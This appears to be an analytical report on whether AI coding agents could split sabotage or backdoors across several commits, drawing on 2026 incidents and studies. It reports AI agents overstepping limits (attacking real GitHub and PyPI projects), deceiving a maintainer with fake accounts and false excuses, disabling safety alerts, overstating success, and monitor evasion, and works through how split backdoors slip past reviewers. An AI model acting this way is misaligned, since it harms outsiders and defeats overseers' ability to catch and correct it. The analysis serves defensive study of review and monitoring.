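The rates also suggest that a model that only occasionally continues sabotage is unlikely to complete a long plan. If a plan has to pass from one session to the next three times, and each new session has a 7% chance of continuing it, all three would continue it about once in 2,900 attempts. This assumes the sessions are independent. If poisoned training or a persistent harmful goal caused the first session to start the sabotage, the same cause would probably lead the later ones to continue it, and the chance that all three do so could be close to 100%.

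Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models gave similarly low figures. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) reports that the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated settings that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. In many of these cases, the model seemed overeager, playing its assigned role too enthusiastically or pushing too hard to reach its goal. When the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour, the rate usually fell close to zero.

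### When a model recognises a test

All four models in AISI's study could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use when the researchers asked them to. This ability could distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks a scenario is fake may do things it wouldn't do in real use, since nobody can get hurt, and the test would then overstate the danger. It may also behave better than usual if it thinks researchers are judging its character, in which case the test would understate the danger.

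Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage, but it also suggested unusually often, without being asked, that it might be in a test. It might therefore have avoided sabotage because it has good values or because it guessed that it was being tested. The models rarely noticed that someone else had written the earlier part of the record, so this deception seems to have worked.

The result from Gram is some evidence, at least for Gemini, against the more worrying distortion, in which models behave well because they recognise the test. If that were happening, a more realistic setting should have made the models behave worse, but they behaved better. However, the researchers' changes also removed the nudges, which would reduce misbehaviour anyway.

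### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took harmful actions against people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see what a skilled attacker could achieve with these models.

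According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at the challenge, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 attempts and went beyond the permitted scope in nine, or about one in five.

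In the most serious case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then mistakenly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a small open-source project on GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* attributes the mistake to the developer's email address, which happened to use a domain name that the agent had already seen in the test network's records. The agent created a GitHub account and submitted a pull request containing a dropper, a program that installs other malicious software.

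Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent changed the code to look harmless, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to merge the pull request. It also used a second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found it useful. Demir didn't know that both accounts belonged to an AI, and the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, assessed it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the pull request.

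The xz attack also used invented supporters, and the excuse about leftover test code is the kind of innocent explanation that the underhanded contests rewarded. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that after reviewers raised problems, the agent called them an honest mistake, appeared to correct them and tried to put malicious code back in. Unlike Jia Tan, the agent was a stranger to the project and had only a few days to earn trust. All the malicious code was in one pull request, where a careful reader could find it, so this was not cross-commit sabotage.

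The agent attacked a stranger's project in an attempt to retrieve the flag, and wasn't working against the people who had set it the task. A company should expect similar behavior when a reviewer or a failing test keeps an agent from finishing a task, even if the agent has no hidden goal.

AISI's own mistakes made the problem worse. In some runs, the instructions prohibited the agent from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with these instructions. Yet some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people because it thought models with safety training didn't need that instruction.

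In a less publicised part of the incident, one agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Nobody had asked it to do this, and later agents found and used what it left. This part of the incident is more relevant to sabotage that takes several steps, because an agent without memory would need such notes to carry out a long plan. However, the messages were public, so AISI could read them once it knew where to look.

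Automated security monitoring raised an alert when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and has found no resulting harm. But the monitoring wasn't designed to watch the agents' work, and AISI admits that in several cases only people's vigilance kept the agents from succeeding.

### Replaying the attack

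AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). When an agent's record of its work on a long task gets too long for the model to process, the model routinely writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers had Mythos 5 write such a summary when it was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the agent continue in a simulation.

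Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 of these facts in the summary. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 runs. This suggests that a prohibition works far better than evidence from which the agent must draw its own conclusion, though 12% is a high failure rate for an explicit order. Orders might work better in the user's original instructions, where an agent would normally find them.

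The researchers also paused the agent and asked it whether the attack would hurt a real person. When given about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the permitted scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task with the same information. Six of the seven models in this comparison often did the same. This gap between the models' answers and actions depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

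An agent's answers to questions about its conduct are therefore a poor guide to what it will do during a difficult task. The same finding is mildly encouraging for code review, because a fresh copy of a model may object to something that a copy working on the task would do. A fresh copy wouldn't help if both copies had a bad goal, and Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer when it had fewer facts.

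Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that Mythos 5 made, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 argued in 90% of its responses that a file of instructions for Claude in the repository suggested a planted character, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, although the year was 2026. Less capable Claude models made such errors less often, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain them.

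The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the training data, so this remains a hypothesis. The errors were one-sided, which is good evidence that confusion wasn't the only cause, but it can't show whether the model in any sense knew its conclusions were wrong.

Anthropic separately replayed the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The attack was therefore not a rare outcome for Mythos 5 from that point.

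### One hundred new scenarios

To see whether the problem went beyond one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges with different details. In each, the agent had a permitted target, a history of failed attempts, and an opportunity to attack somebody outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't.

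| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
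| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 mostly declined because the attack was wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might succeed, and OpenAI's two later models attempted attacks more often. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

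Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour in tests to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Even allowing for the runs that Opus 4.8 couldn't finish, this suggests that the pre-release tests didn't cover the situations in which the two models differ.

Models were also much more likely to continue an attack than to start one. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever tried to deliver malicious code in the new scenarios, but both often continued when the researchers placed them in the middle of the July attack. According to XenoSpectrum's account of Anthropic's replay, agents were less likely to attack if they recognised the harm early, but they almost never stopped once they had begun. For cross-commit sabotage, the first commit would therefore be the best place to intervene, although it also looks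 the most innocent.

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as made up, so it may have attacked on the assumption that nobody could be harmed. But models' reasoning sometimes includes the same claim when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal work. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has described the test as fake.

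### Why newer models did better

Anthropic and AISI agree that Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but XenoSpectrum notes that they differ on the reason. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models attacked less because they recognised that they were being tested. In only 2% of its runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was being tested, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

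Some direct evidence supports Anthropic's explanation. When Anthropic added more training on good behaviour, a model produced less biased reasoning on a test it had not trained on. But the models' behaviour also depends heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's simulation of a different incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1% of runs. Because results for the same models differ so much between tests, no single percentage can represent a model's inclination to cause harm, and neither explanation for the improvement is firmly established.

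### Four other incidents

The other incident was one of four that Anthropic investigated in September 2026, all separate from AISI's. They happened in Anthropic's own hacking tests, which used challenges from one outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Four models attacked real systems in seven runs, the earliest in January 2026.

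The worst incident again involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which Mythos 5 then used to enter a security company's database. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, but after further study it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

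These four cases lack some of the most disturbing features of AISI's. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents. It also searched about 481 million records from its tests, training and other internal work and found nothing else as serious. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic nonetheless considers the July attack and the PyPI attack comparably serious.

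Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage in an agent's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's insistence that nothing was real persuaded them too. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happened did catch it. A code reviewer has the same problem when an agent's commit message gives a sincere-sounding but wrong account of why a change is safe.

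### Ordinary coding work

Hacking tests are unusual because researchers turn off the agent's safeguards and tell it to attack something. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved during normal programming. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that during two internal coding tasks, the agents weakened or switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was investigating whether its models have a broader tendency to avoid monitoring.

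Of the known incidents, this incident is the closest to sabotage of a company's own code, because it left the company less able to see what its models were doing. But a programmer might turn off an alert just because it was annoying. Without knowing why the agents did it, or whether they spread the changes over several commits, nobody can call it deliberate sabotage, let alone cross-commit sabotage.

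Researchers examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public collection called SWE-chat and from their own work, and found that serious misconduct was uncommon but not negligible. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained one of an agent overstating its success. The researchers counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

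Some agents merged their own pull requests without authorisation. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved the work, or disabled tests after reasoning that they should not do so. In one session, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only blank answers. It then invented the user's decisions and committed them to the project as settled.

An AI judge classified the sessions, and a second model argued for an innocent explanation of each severe case. The researchers mainly tried to avoid false accusations, so they may have missed some real misconduct. They also warn against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

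These rates show how often the protections that a saboteur would have to defeat fail for other reasons. An agent that merges its own work without permission, for example, has no need to split a backdoor into innocent-looking pieces, because nobody reads the code before it is merged. The rates do not estimate sabotage itself. The agents mostly seemed to want to look successful, and the study searched session records for bad conduct. Neither category would have covered an agent that wrote a subtle flaw, reported its work accurately and left the tests alone.

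Ordinary cases, in which an agent weakens a check without intending sabotage, also make real sabotage harder to recognise. If one session in 10,000 involved sabotage, and the agent weakened a check each time, a company would find about 190 ordinary cases for every case of sabotage.

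## Whether many small steps are easier to catch than one

Splitting a backdoor across five commits gives reviewers five chances to catch it instead of one. Whether this makes the sabotage easier to stop depends on how much harder each piece is to recognise than the whole backdoor, and on what the company does after it catches a piece.

### Five reviews against one

Suppose reviewers catch each of *n* harmful commits with probability *p*, and would catch the same sabotage in a single commit with probability *q*. If the reviews are independent, all *n* commits pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Splitting helps the saboteur only if (1 − p)ⁿ is greater than 1 − q, so *p* has to be below 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n).

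A backdoor that reviewers would catch 60% of the time in one commit passes 40% of the time. The table shows how hard to spot each piece must be for a backdoor split across several commits to pass more often.

| Number of commits | Splitting helps only if reviewers catch each one less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 37% of the time |
| 3 | 26% of the time |
| 5 | 17% of the time |
| 10 | 9% of the time |
| 20 | 4.5% of the time |

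Splitting sabotage across five commits helps the saboteur only if it cuts the chance of a catch at each review by more than two-thirds. If it cuts the chance only to 25%, all five commits pass 24% of the time, and the saboteur would have done better with one commit. If it cuts the chance to 10%, all five pass 59% of the time.

The formula unrealistically gives every commit the same *p*. In the kettle example, only the reviewer of the spreadsheet page had anything to catch. If four commits in a plan of five are harmless when they merge, and reviewers catch the completing commit 30% of the time, the plan still succeeds 70% of the time after five reviews. Extra reviews therefore add little against cross-commit sabotage unless reviewers look beyond the diff. The argument works much better against a saboteur who plants five separate backdoors, each with a visible flaw.

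The comparison also assumes that somebody reads each commit. Random gaps in review favour the single commit. Suppose that reviewers catch each of the five pieces 16% of the time when they read it, and the single commit 60% of the time. If they read everything, all five pieces pass 42% of the time and the single commit passes 40% of the time. If half of all commits, chosen at random, merge unread, those figures rise to 66% and 70%, because the single commit has to get through only once. Splitting has the advantage if reviewers mostly skip small, routine changes, since it produces changes of that kind.

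### When reviews fail together

The reviews are independent if missing one piece of the sabotage doesn't make missing the next more likely. Suppose half of a company's reviewers know the payment code well enough to catch a piece one time in three, and the other half never catch one, so the average catch rate is 17%. If the company picks a reviewer at random for each of five commits, all five pass 40% of the time. If one randomly chosen reviewer reads all five, they all pass 57% of the time, because half the time that person can't recognise any of them. In the extreme case, whatever hides the first piece also hides the rest, so five reviews catch the sabotage no more often than one would, and all five commits pass 83% of the time.

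AI reviewers make this a bigger worry, because a company may use the same model for every commit. Anthropic had a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking the AI monitors that read the transcripts of Anthropic's agents. The monitors caught most kinds of attack but almost never the best one. An agent that used it ten times would be only slightly easier to catch than one that used it once. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover such an attack without help, so the result is better evidence of how repeated checks can fail than of how often they do.

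Dependence can also help the defender. A reviewer who has already sent back two strange commits from an agent will probably read the third more carefully, so *p* is higher for later pieces than for earlier ones.

### How Anthropic classifies sabotage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes eight pathways by which sabotage by the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 could help bring about a catastrophe. It rates each pathway's frequency (how often the model would have to misbehave) and complexity (how difficult the hardest single action would be). It also assesses how much reassurance comes from the model's apparent lack of inclination to sabotage and how much comes from monitoring.

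| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of inclination | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance in safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors for future models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Diffuse underperformance takes little skill, since the model could simply write slow or buggy code or spend time on unpromising ideas. To do serious harm, it would have to do this very often while keeping its error rate close enough to normal that nobody investigated. Monitors offer weak protection because a model can work badly without writing down any reason. Anthropic estimated that such behaviour was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all critical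 research.

Targeted sabotage needs only a few actions, such as reversing the result of an important experiment. However, it is hard to find an important experiment that nobody will check. Anthropic tries not to rely heavily on any single result, and it investigates findings further as it comes to depend on them.

A backdoor meant for future models has to be easy for them to find without people noticing it. Anthropic reviews security-related code more consistently than early research code, and ordinary defences such as limits on network traffic might stop anyone from using the backdoor. In April, Anthropic also described automated tests that confirm, for instance, that two computers that shouldn't exchange data still can't. These tests check the system that results from a change, so splitting the change over several commits wouldn't help a saboteur get past them.

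Cross-commit sabotage is hard to place in this classification. Anthropic rates backdoors as low in frequency, but also says a useful one could take many attempts. Complexity is measured only by the hardest single action, so a plan of five easy commits would score low, even though choosing five that work together could be very hard. Anthropic treats that difficulty separately, as a problem of carrying a plan from one session to the next.

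### Whether one catch is enough

Anthropic argues that catching a small share of attempts at either backdoors or targeted sabotage would probably prevent a catastrophe. A few clear cases could lead the company to search for the others, and to retrain the model, monitor it more closely or remove it from important work. If monitoring catches 10% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 41% after five attempts, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

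The same arithmetic implies that a model that keeps trying gets an average of nine attempts through before the first is caught. Reviewers then have to find those earlier flaws. The kernel developers who reread the University of Minnesota's commits after one discovery found dozens of flaws that still needed repair, but nobody knows how many they missed. If reviewers find each of nine earlier flaws 80% of the time, they find all nine only 13% of the time.

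A search may not need to find every piece of a split backdoor to stop it. Suppose a search has an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw. If an agent has planted five separate backdoors, at least one survives 97% of the time. If it has planted one backdoor that needs five pieces to work, the backdoor survives only 3% of the time, because removing any piece disables it. Splitting a backdoor therefore makes it easier to disable, but each piece also looks more innocent than a whole backdoor, so the search would probably find it less often.

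Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview added an argument that a model which attacks once will probably attack again. Suppose the model attacks independently with probability *p* at each of *n* good opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and is then about 37% if *n* is large. Anthropic concludes that even a model trying to attack exactly once would more likely attack either never or at least twice. (The formula in its footnote is for the chance of exactly one attack, not the reverse, but the percentages are right.)

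This is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because most of the remaining 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. At that rate of attack, the model has a 37% chance of never attacking and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice. Among models that attack at all, 58% do so only once, and the share is higher for models that attack less often. A model that attacks once is more likely than not to attack again only when the expected number of attacks is above about 1.3. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable for a model with a lasting goal and many opportunities, but not for one that rarely misbehaves.

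Two attempts may not be enough for monitors to catch the agent. The chance of catching at least one is 96% if monitors detect 80% of attempts, but only 19% if they detect 10%. Anthropic's best guess is that its monitors detect most kinds of dangerous action in a transcript, except deliberate underperformance. But a transcript can include the agent's written reasoning, and someone reading a diff has much less evidence.

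A catch sets off a search only if the reviewer suspects sabotage. If the flaw could be an honest mistake, the reviewer may just ask for a fix and move on. Suppose reviewers catch 10% of attempts but recognise only one catch in ten as possible sabotage. Ten attempts then have about a 10% chance of setting off a search, compared with 65% if reviewers recognised every catch as possible sabotage, and it would take about 105 attempts to reach 65%. Each fix still removes one piece, which can stop a plan that needs every piece, but the agent can try again.

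Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test how well its follow-up investigations work, and that they may miss subtle misbehaviour that leaves no clear evidence. It is also less likely to investigate rare failures with no obvious path to a serious incident, and the pieces of a backdoor would often fit that description.

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's ordinary mistakes include writing vulnerable code and making simple errors that cause a safety method to look less promising than it is. Staff who know this check the model's work instead of taking its claims at face value, so they may find more flaws. But they can also explain each flaw as an ordinary mistake, which makes sabotage harder to recognize.

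### Plans that have to outlast a session

Sabotage that takes several commits may also take several sessions, and in February Anthropic counted this as a protection. The model could pass a plan from one session to others only through code, internal messages or something it persuaded a user to post. These are all plain text, and staff or automatic monitors see much of it. If a complicated plan reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, somebody would probably notice. The first attempt to spread a plan might also fail, or make other sessions behave strangely. Anthropic also didn't think Opus 4.6 could work out a complex plan afresh in each session without writing down reasoning that would reveal it.

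This is a good argument against a conspiracy among hundreds of sessions, but the kettle refund needs only two, and the first doesn't have to send the second anything that looks like a plan. Once the first session has deleted the check, the gap stays in the company's codebase, where any later session that opens the charging function for an ordinary task can see it.

Anthropic's backdoor pathway assumes that a future model will find a backdoor that people have overlooked. If it can do so without a note on where to look, a later session of the same model might also recognise a half-finished backdoor.

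To complete the backdoor in a later session, an agent would have to work on the right code, notice the gap and try to exploit it. Suppose the chance of all this is one in 1,000 per session. Over 1,000 sessions, the chance that at least one completes the backdoor is 63%, so repetition helps the saboteur. But honest agents and human programmers also read the code and may repair the gap. If each session is ten times as likely to repair the gap as to exploit it, the repair comes first about 91% of the time.

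The codebase can replace messages between sessions, but it can't give them a shared motive, so how much protection remains depends on where the bad intent comes from. A model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances would have to encounter them at least twice while working on the same code. A model with a lasting harmful goal would have that goal in every session. An attacker who poisoned the model's training could also teach it the plan, so sessions wouldn't have to pass it on. Anthropic concedes that its protections could be less effective in this case, although the model would still have to adapt the plan to situations the attacker hadn't foreseen.

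### What METR disputed

METR examined a separate, nearly identical version of the February report's sabotage section. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. It accepted Anthropic's conclusions about backdoors and targeted sabotage, and found the analysis of both sufficient. It only "mostly" agreed about diffuse underperformance, where Anthropic relies heavily on tests of the model's inclinations.

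METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 could probably tell that many of those tests were artificial, and that Anthropic hadn't studied closely enough how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also listed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For instance, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the methods of checking differed. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

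That uncertainty matters for backdoors because Anthropic cites the same claim to argue that the model isn't subtle enough to get them past its monitors. METR didn't think the uncertainty overturned the conclusion, and the other defences against backdoors may justify that view. But the assumed catch rate is less well supported as a result.

METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

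METR pointed out that when plans pass between sessions, a signal that leads one copy of Claude to misbehave might also work on a monitor that reads it, since the monitor is a Claude model too. This is another way for checks to fail together. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews, testing pull request review with simulated attacks, and extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% of prompts to nearly all. By April, Anthropic's monitors covered most prompts in the agent tools its staff used most.

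In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about a different risk, that AI might automate research. METR did agree with Anthropic about sabotage, but it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR later studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. A rogue deployment is a different pathway from backdoors, and a minimal one could fall far short of a catastrophe, but the finding is less reassuring than METR's review in March.

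### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published estimate of the risk has gradually risen. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk very low but not completely negligible. It used almost the same words in February, and in April it rated Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model.

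Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The report covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the disclosures to 30 July and 4 August, so Anthropic changed the rating before it had finished studying what the incidents meant for the argument.

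The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the overall risk rating of "low" but thinks the reasoning is too confident. He points out that Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misbehaviour, such as poisoned training, as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so the overall rating couldn't have been "very low".

The August report still relies on one catch being enough, in an argument with four steps: a model that tries to cause harm will probably try several times, many of those attempts will be visible to monitors, Anthropic will detect at least one, and it will then prevent the damage. This part of the argument covers only threats that Anthropic could reverse and excludes diffuse underperformance. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, there is a 66% chance that all four hold. At 80% per step, the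 chance is 41%.

A model that could hide one sabotage attempt could probably also hide several, so more attempts would add little to the chance of catching it. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, and it accepts that many of its later claims would fail if this one did.

Mowshowitz doubts that harmful intent would stand out from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. If it didn't stand out, Anthropic could detect an attempt and not realise it should start a search. He also objects that Anthropic ran tests 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and noticed the resulting attacks on real systems only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

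US Representative Casar's office made a similar complaint in a letter to Anthropic. Anthropic said at the time that the earliest attack was in April and went undetected for about three months. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a later investigation, Anthropic found an attack from January that had gone unnoticed for at least five months.

Anthropic's main monitoring mostly didn't cover these test runs, so they don't show that the monitoring would miss a backdoor in Anthropic's own codebase. But a search can work well even when the process that should start it fails. Anthropic found the attacks once it looked, but it started looking because of another company's discovery.

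The August argument has also had less outside scrutiny than February's. For its March review, METR saw the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed either review. It made no redactions to the second. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

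## Reviewing commits together

The reviewer who approved the shop's spreadsheet page didn't know that the charging function no longer checked quantities. Cross-commit review means reading several commits, or the code they jointly produce, together so that the reviewer can see facts like this. Comparing every commit with every other isn't practical, because 1,000 merged commits form 499,500 possible pairs and far more groups of three. Each workable form of cross-commit review therefore picks a smaller amount of code to read together.

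### What to read together

A team can use Git to compare today's codebase with the one from two months ago and read the combined changes from all the commits in between as a single diff. In the shop's case, the deleted check and the new page would appear in the same diff. The combined diff is often shorter than the separate ones put together because it omits lines that one commit added and another removed. But two months of work by a busy team could still run to tens of thousands of lines, and the reader has to realise that changes in two distant files are connected. The method also fails if the pieces are years apart, as the contributions to accidental vulnerabilities often are.

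Reading everything a change touches avoids that problem. The reviewer opens each function that the new code calls, and each place that uses a function the commit has altered. For the spreadsheet page, this leads directly to the charging function, where the reviewer can see that the check is missing, no matter when somebody deleted it. But it is hard to know where to stop. If every function calls five others, following the calls three levels down means reading 155 functions.

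Tracing data lets the reviewer read only the code along one path. The reviewer starts where an outsider can supply data, such as an uploaded spreadsheet, and follows it to a sensitive operation, such as charging a card, asking at each step whether any code has checked it yet. Software can do much of this work. Tracing also gives the reviewer a specific harm to test for, while the reviewer of a completing commit usually has to think of one unaided. But somebody must first decide which inputs and operations matter, and tracing doesn't help with sabotage that involves no sensitive operation, such as gradually slowing down a page.

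Reviewers usually reread all of one author's commits because they already suspect that author, as kernel developers did with the University of Minnesota's commits. Doing so can provide evidence of intent, because flaws that all weaken the same protection are easier to notice when read one after another. With coding agents, though, it isn't obvious who counts as the author. If one model writes most of a company's code, reviewing its commits means reviewing most of the codebase. Grouping commits by session, by model version or by the person who assigned the task would probably be more useful. None of these groupings helps if half of the flaw is in code that an honest programmer wrote years ago.

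An audit of the whole codebase ignores commit history and looks for harmful behaviour that the current code allows, which amounts to testing H(Sₙ) directly. A missing check looks the same whether the flaw took one commit or forty to introduce. The auditor loses some evidence, however, because the commit message that called the check redundant is only in the history.

### What human reviewers find

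All five forms rely on someone recognising the flaw once the relevant code is in view. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the security organisation OWASP's view that secure code review is probably the most effective way to find security bugs early, but the results of experiments with planted flaws are less encouraging.

One of them used almost the same flaw as the kettle example. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them experienced programmers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code given to 80 participants contained an SQL injection vulnerability. The code given to the other 66 didn't check the limits of a number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. The researchers didn't mention security until after the first review. They then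 told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Missing check on a quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Programmers learn to recognise SQL injection from textbooks, but a missing check leaves nothing odd to see in the code. Both flaws could be found from the diff alone. The reviewer of the shop's spreadsheet page had a harder task, because the gap was in a file the diff didn't show. Two-thirds of the participants failed even the easier task, despite the warning.

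Some participants who succeeded on the second attempt might have done so without the warning, just by looking again. However, the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and nobody who missed it the first time reported it the second time. This suggests the warning changed what people were looking for. Several participants said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so finding it may have led them to stop looking.

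*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly. The researchers divided 150 participants into four groups and gave them 160 lines of code with two vulnerabilities. The program wrote users' passwords to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, 3% found the logging flaw and 21% found the use of MD5. Of the 41 asked to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the use of MD5.

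The paper describes this as making detection eight times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate itself rose about fifteenfold for one flaw and threefold for the other. The two remaining groups also received a checklist, and neither did significantly better than the group given only the one-sentence instruction, even though one checklist had only seven items and covered both flaws.

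Participants' explanations are relevant to sabotage across commits because some relied on assumptions about code or people outside the diff. One person who had looked for security problems but missed the MD5 flaw expected that the method could be "configured in another part of the software". Another, who had no instructions, assumed that somebody would carry out a separate security assessment. The kettle reviewer made a similar assumption about the charging function.

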